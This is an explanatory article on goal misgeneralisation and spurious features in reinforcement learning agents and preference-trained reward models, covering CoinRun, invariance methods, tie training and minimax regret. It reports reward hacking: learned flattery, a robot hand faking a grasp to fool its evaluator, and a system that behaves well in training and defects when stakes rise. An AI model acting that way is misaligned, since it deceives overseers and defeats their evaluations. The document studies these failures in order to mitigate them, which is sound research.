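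The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. A further test showed that even the wrong goal was ambiguous. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor kept going right through it all 114 times.

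Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish policies that pursue the wrong goal from incompetent ones by comparing two explanations of a policy's behaviour: a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and a mixture of fixed programs without goals. They count a policy's failure as goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward but the first explanation makes its behaviour more probable. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

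### How far the comparison with spurious features goes

The end of the level plays the same role as grass in the photos of cows. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) formalise this comparison in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*. In their setting, the input X contains both a spurious feature Z(X) and a stable feature that predicts the label Y about as well as the whole input does.

They then borrow two terms from AI safety: the base objective, which is what training optimises (here, predicting Y from X), and the mesa-objective, which is what the trained model pursues. Inner alignment means the two objectives agree. A model that has learned to predict Y from Z(X) has the wrong mesa-objective, and a change of environment exposes the difference. They conclude that any method against spurious correlations of this kind can improve inner alignment.

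For classifiers, this follows almost directly from the definitions. It's less clear how much carries over to agents, and Liu and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning and language models don't fit their definition perfectly. A classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows and an agent that pursues the wrong goal fail for the same underlying reason, but the comparison leaves out the agent's ability to plan and act competently, which is what makes a wrong goal dangerous.

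*AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, gives IRM a similar but smaller role. It treats goal misgeneralisation as one of two main challenges that distribution shift poses for alignment. It groups IRM, risk extrapolation and worst-case training as "cross-distribution aggregation" remedies, because all three combine the losses from several training distributions. It also lists a fine-tuning method that moves a network away from solutions based on spurious features, and methods that widen the training data. It has no separate category for disentanglement.

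### Reward models that favour length and flattery

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, the reward model can learn to reward length or flattery.

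Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show why collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't fix this. They analyse direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simple model whose scores are weighted sums of features, and as long as the scores stay small, the learned weights θ satisfy

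Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Here μ is the average difference in features between the chosen and the rejected answer, Σ contains the average products of those differences, and β is a constant. Suppose that the two answers in each pair differ by 1 in quality and by 1 in length, that people choose the better answer in 55% of pairs and the longer one in 60%, and that the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. Then μ is 0.1 for quality and 0.2 for length. Apart from the factor 2/β, these are also the weights, so a good short answer scores 0.1 below a bad long one. A larger sample would only make the estimates of these averages more precise.

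Matching methods from domain generalisation can be applied to rewards with little change. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat values of a named spurious factor as domains, for example by binning answers by length. They add an MMD penalty on differences in rewards between bins. One version compares all answers across bins, and the other compares chosen and rejected answers separately.

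They tested this on questions in which the user proposes the correct answer but sounds unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20%. After training with the ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of the test questions. This share was 62.64% with overall matching and 19.78% with matching within the chosen and rejected groups.

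The gap between the two versions resembles the problem with label shift. In the training data, 80% of the answers with the phrase are chosen, compared with 20% of those without it, so overall matching penalises even a perfect reward model. Because the user was right in every question, the test measures only a verbal habit, not willingness to endorse a false claim.

Matching inside the groups could also lower accuracy. In a test on film reviews, it reduced the bias associated with comedy from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy on reviews that mention comedy fell from 75.8% to 56.4%. On restaurant reviews that mention price, it reduced the bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 99.0%.

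Matching requires someone to name the spurious factor. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a disentangling method meant to avoid this. CausalRM divides a language model's internal features into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A decoder learns to rebuild the original features from both parts. An adversary learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while gradient reversal trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. A further penalty limits how much information the causal part holds.

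The table compares CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and with InfoRM, which limits information but doesn't split the features. The first two columns show how often each reward model scored a right solution to a maths problem above a wrong one. The third shows the accuracy of a language model trained with that reward model. The last column shows how many points each reward model lost on dialogue after the researchers added a stock opening phrase mostly to the chosen answers in its training data.

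| Reward model | Familiar maths sets | New maths sets | Trained model, new maths sets | Loss from stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 83.1% | 11.4 |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 49.9% | 4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 89.6% | 1.7 |

CausalRM's average reward also hardly varied with solution length. But all three reward models did better on the new maths sets than on the familiar ones, so the new sets are a weak test of how the models handle a harmful shift. InfoRM also avoided most of the loss from the stock phrase, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from limiting information.

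Nothing in CausalRM's objective justifies calling the first part causal. If length predicts people's choices in training, the adversary can use it, so the encoder has to remove it from the *non-causal* part. Only the limit on information then discourages keeping length in the causal part. CausalRM uses no domain labels, which could show that length is an unstable predictor across domains.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* learns invariant kernels to handle several shortcuts at once. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) identifies the non-spurious hidden factors, then trains the reward model on them.

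Moya and colleagues instead change the data by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature. They randomly label one answer in each pair as the winner. In the example above, adding one tie per ordinary comparison halves the weight on length to 0.1, and adding three reduces it to 0.05. The weight on quality stays at 0.1, so with three ties the good short answer wins. The ties work like an extra domain in which length carries no information.

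A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the ties with the largest difference in score. They fine-tuned a small language model to recommend hotels, using data in which seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, were correlated with better hotels, and tested it on data in which that correlation was reversed. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, safe answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test, and accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. In both tasks the researchers knew which details were spurious and could change them exactly.

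### What the training data must contain

Neither approach would have helped the original CoinRun agent, because going right leads to the reward in all of its training levels, however we divide them into domains. That rule satisfies IRM's condition, and its errors are equal across domains, so V-REx would not penalise it. A disentangling method might represent the coin and the position separately, but the training data would still give no evidence for pursuing the coin rather than the position.

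The training data must include some levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. Such levels can help ordinary training too, as the 2% of levels with randomly placed coins did. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that training can still produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal when there are too few of these levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the goals differ in only 1% of levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training can stop with that agent.

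One remedy is to minimise the agent's worst regret, the gap between its return on a level and the best possible return there. If an agent in a maze always runs to the corner where the cheese usually lies, an adversary searches for mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and training concentrates on those. An agent within 0.02 of the optimum for this objective is also within 0.02 of the best average return on any mix of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, agents trained with regret-based methods misgeneralised less than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though they still sometimes failed.

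Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that developers can train on the levels that separate the goals, and that the reward on those levels reliably favours the intended goal. The second assumption is especially doubtful when the reward comes from human approval. *AI Alignment* describes a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself where it only appeared to the camera to be holding it, which fooled the human evaluator.

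Learning invariant features could make an AI system more likely to pursue the wrong goal. The label is the evaluator's approval, and the appearance of a grasp causes that approval whether or not the hand holds the ball. If real and apparent grasps coincide more often in one training domain than in another, appearance still predicts approval equally well in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) would then select the appearance of a grasp as the feature to use and discard whether the hand holds the ball.

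Language-model agents face a similar problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that a small error in the learned objective can affect many later actions in a long task. Scoring each intermediate step helps when people can check the steps, but the evidence comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that such scoring detects an agent with the wrong objective. Training with ties is also limited by what people can judge. In a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a reader points out that people may be able to judge only whether an answer looks good, even after careful inspection. The reply concedes that ties can't take a model beyond that judgement, though they can reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance.

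A capable system might also recognise when it is in training. *Distributional Shifts*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes a system that behaves well until a wrong answer would have serious consequences. Liu and colleagues hope that methods against spurious correlations can help with such deception. But the system would behave correctly in every training domain, so a penalty computed from its behaviour there would not correct its goal.

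### Keeping several goals open and asking

When the training data fit more than one goal, developers can keep several candidates instead of letting training settle on one. For two reward models h₁ and h₂, a simple objective is

min L(h₁) + L(h₂) − λD(h₁, h₂).

L is the loss on the labelled training data, and D measures how much the two models disagree on unlabelled examples from the new setting. Without D, both models might learn to reward going right. With D, one can learn to reward getting the coin and the other reaching the end of the level. A person then looks at a level with the coin in the middle and says which model is right. If every answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten answers are enough to pick one model from about a thousand.

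Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training determined whether colour or shape mattered, so only the designer can say whether this was a mistake, and it can be necessary to ask them.

Several proposals use parts of this approach. *Causal representation learning as a technique to prevent goal misgeneralization* suggests active learning, in which the system requests the data that would best separate correlated features, but warns that some human preferences may not be identifiable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that notice an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert. Asking could help when no level available before deployment distinguishes between the goals.

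The ACE agent in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* kept learning in the levels with moved coins, but without reward information. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. An agent can learn from unlabelled levels that two goals differ, but not which one the designer wants. Unless the agent asks, the choice has to come from assumptions built into the method.

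Asking a person to choose the intended goal works only if that goal is among the candidates and the person can recognise it. An evaluator who sees the robotic hand through the same camera will give the same wrong answer again, so the evaluator also needs to see it from a second angle.
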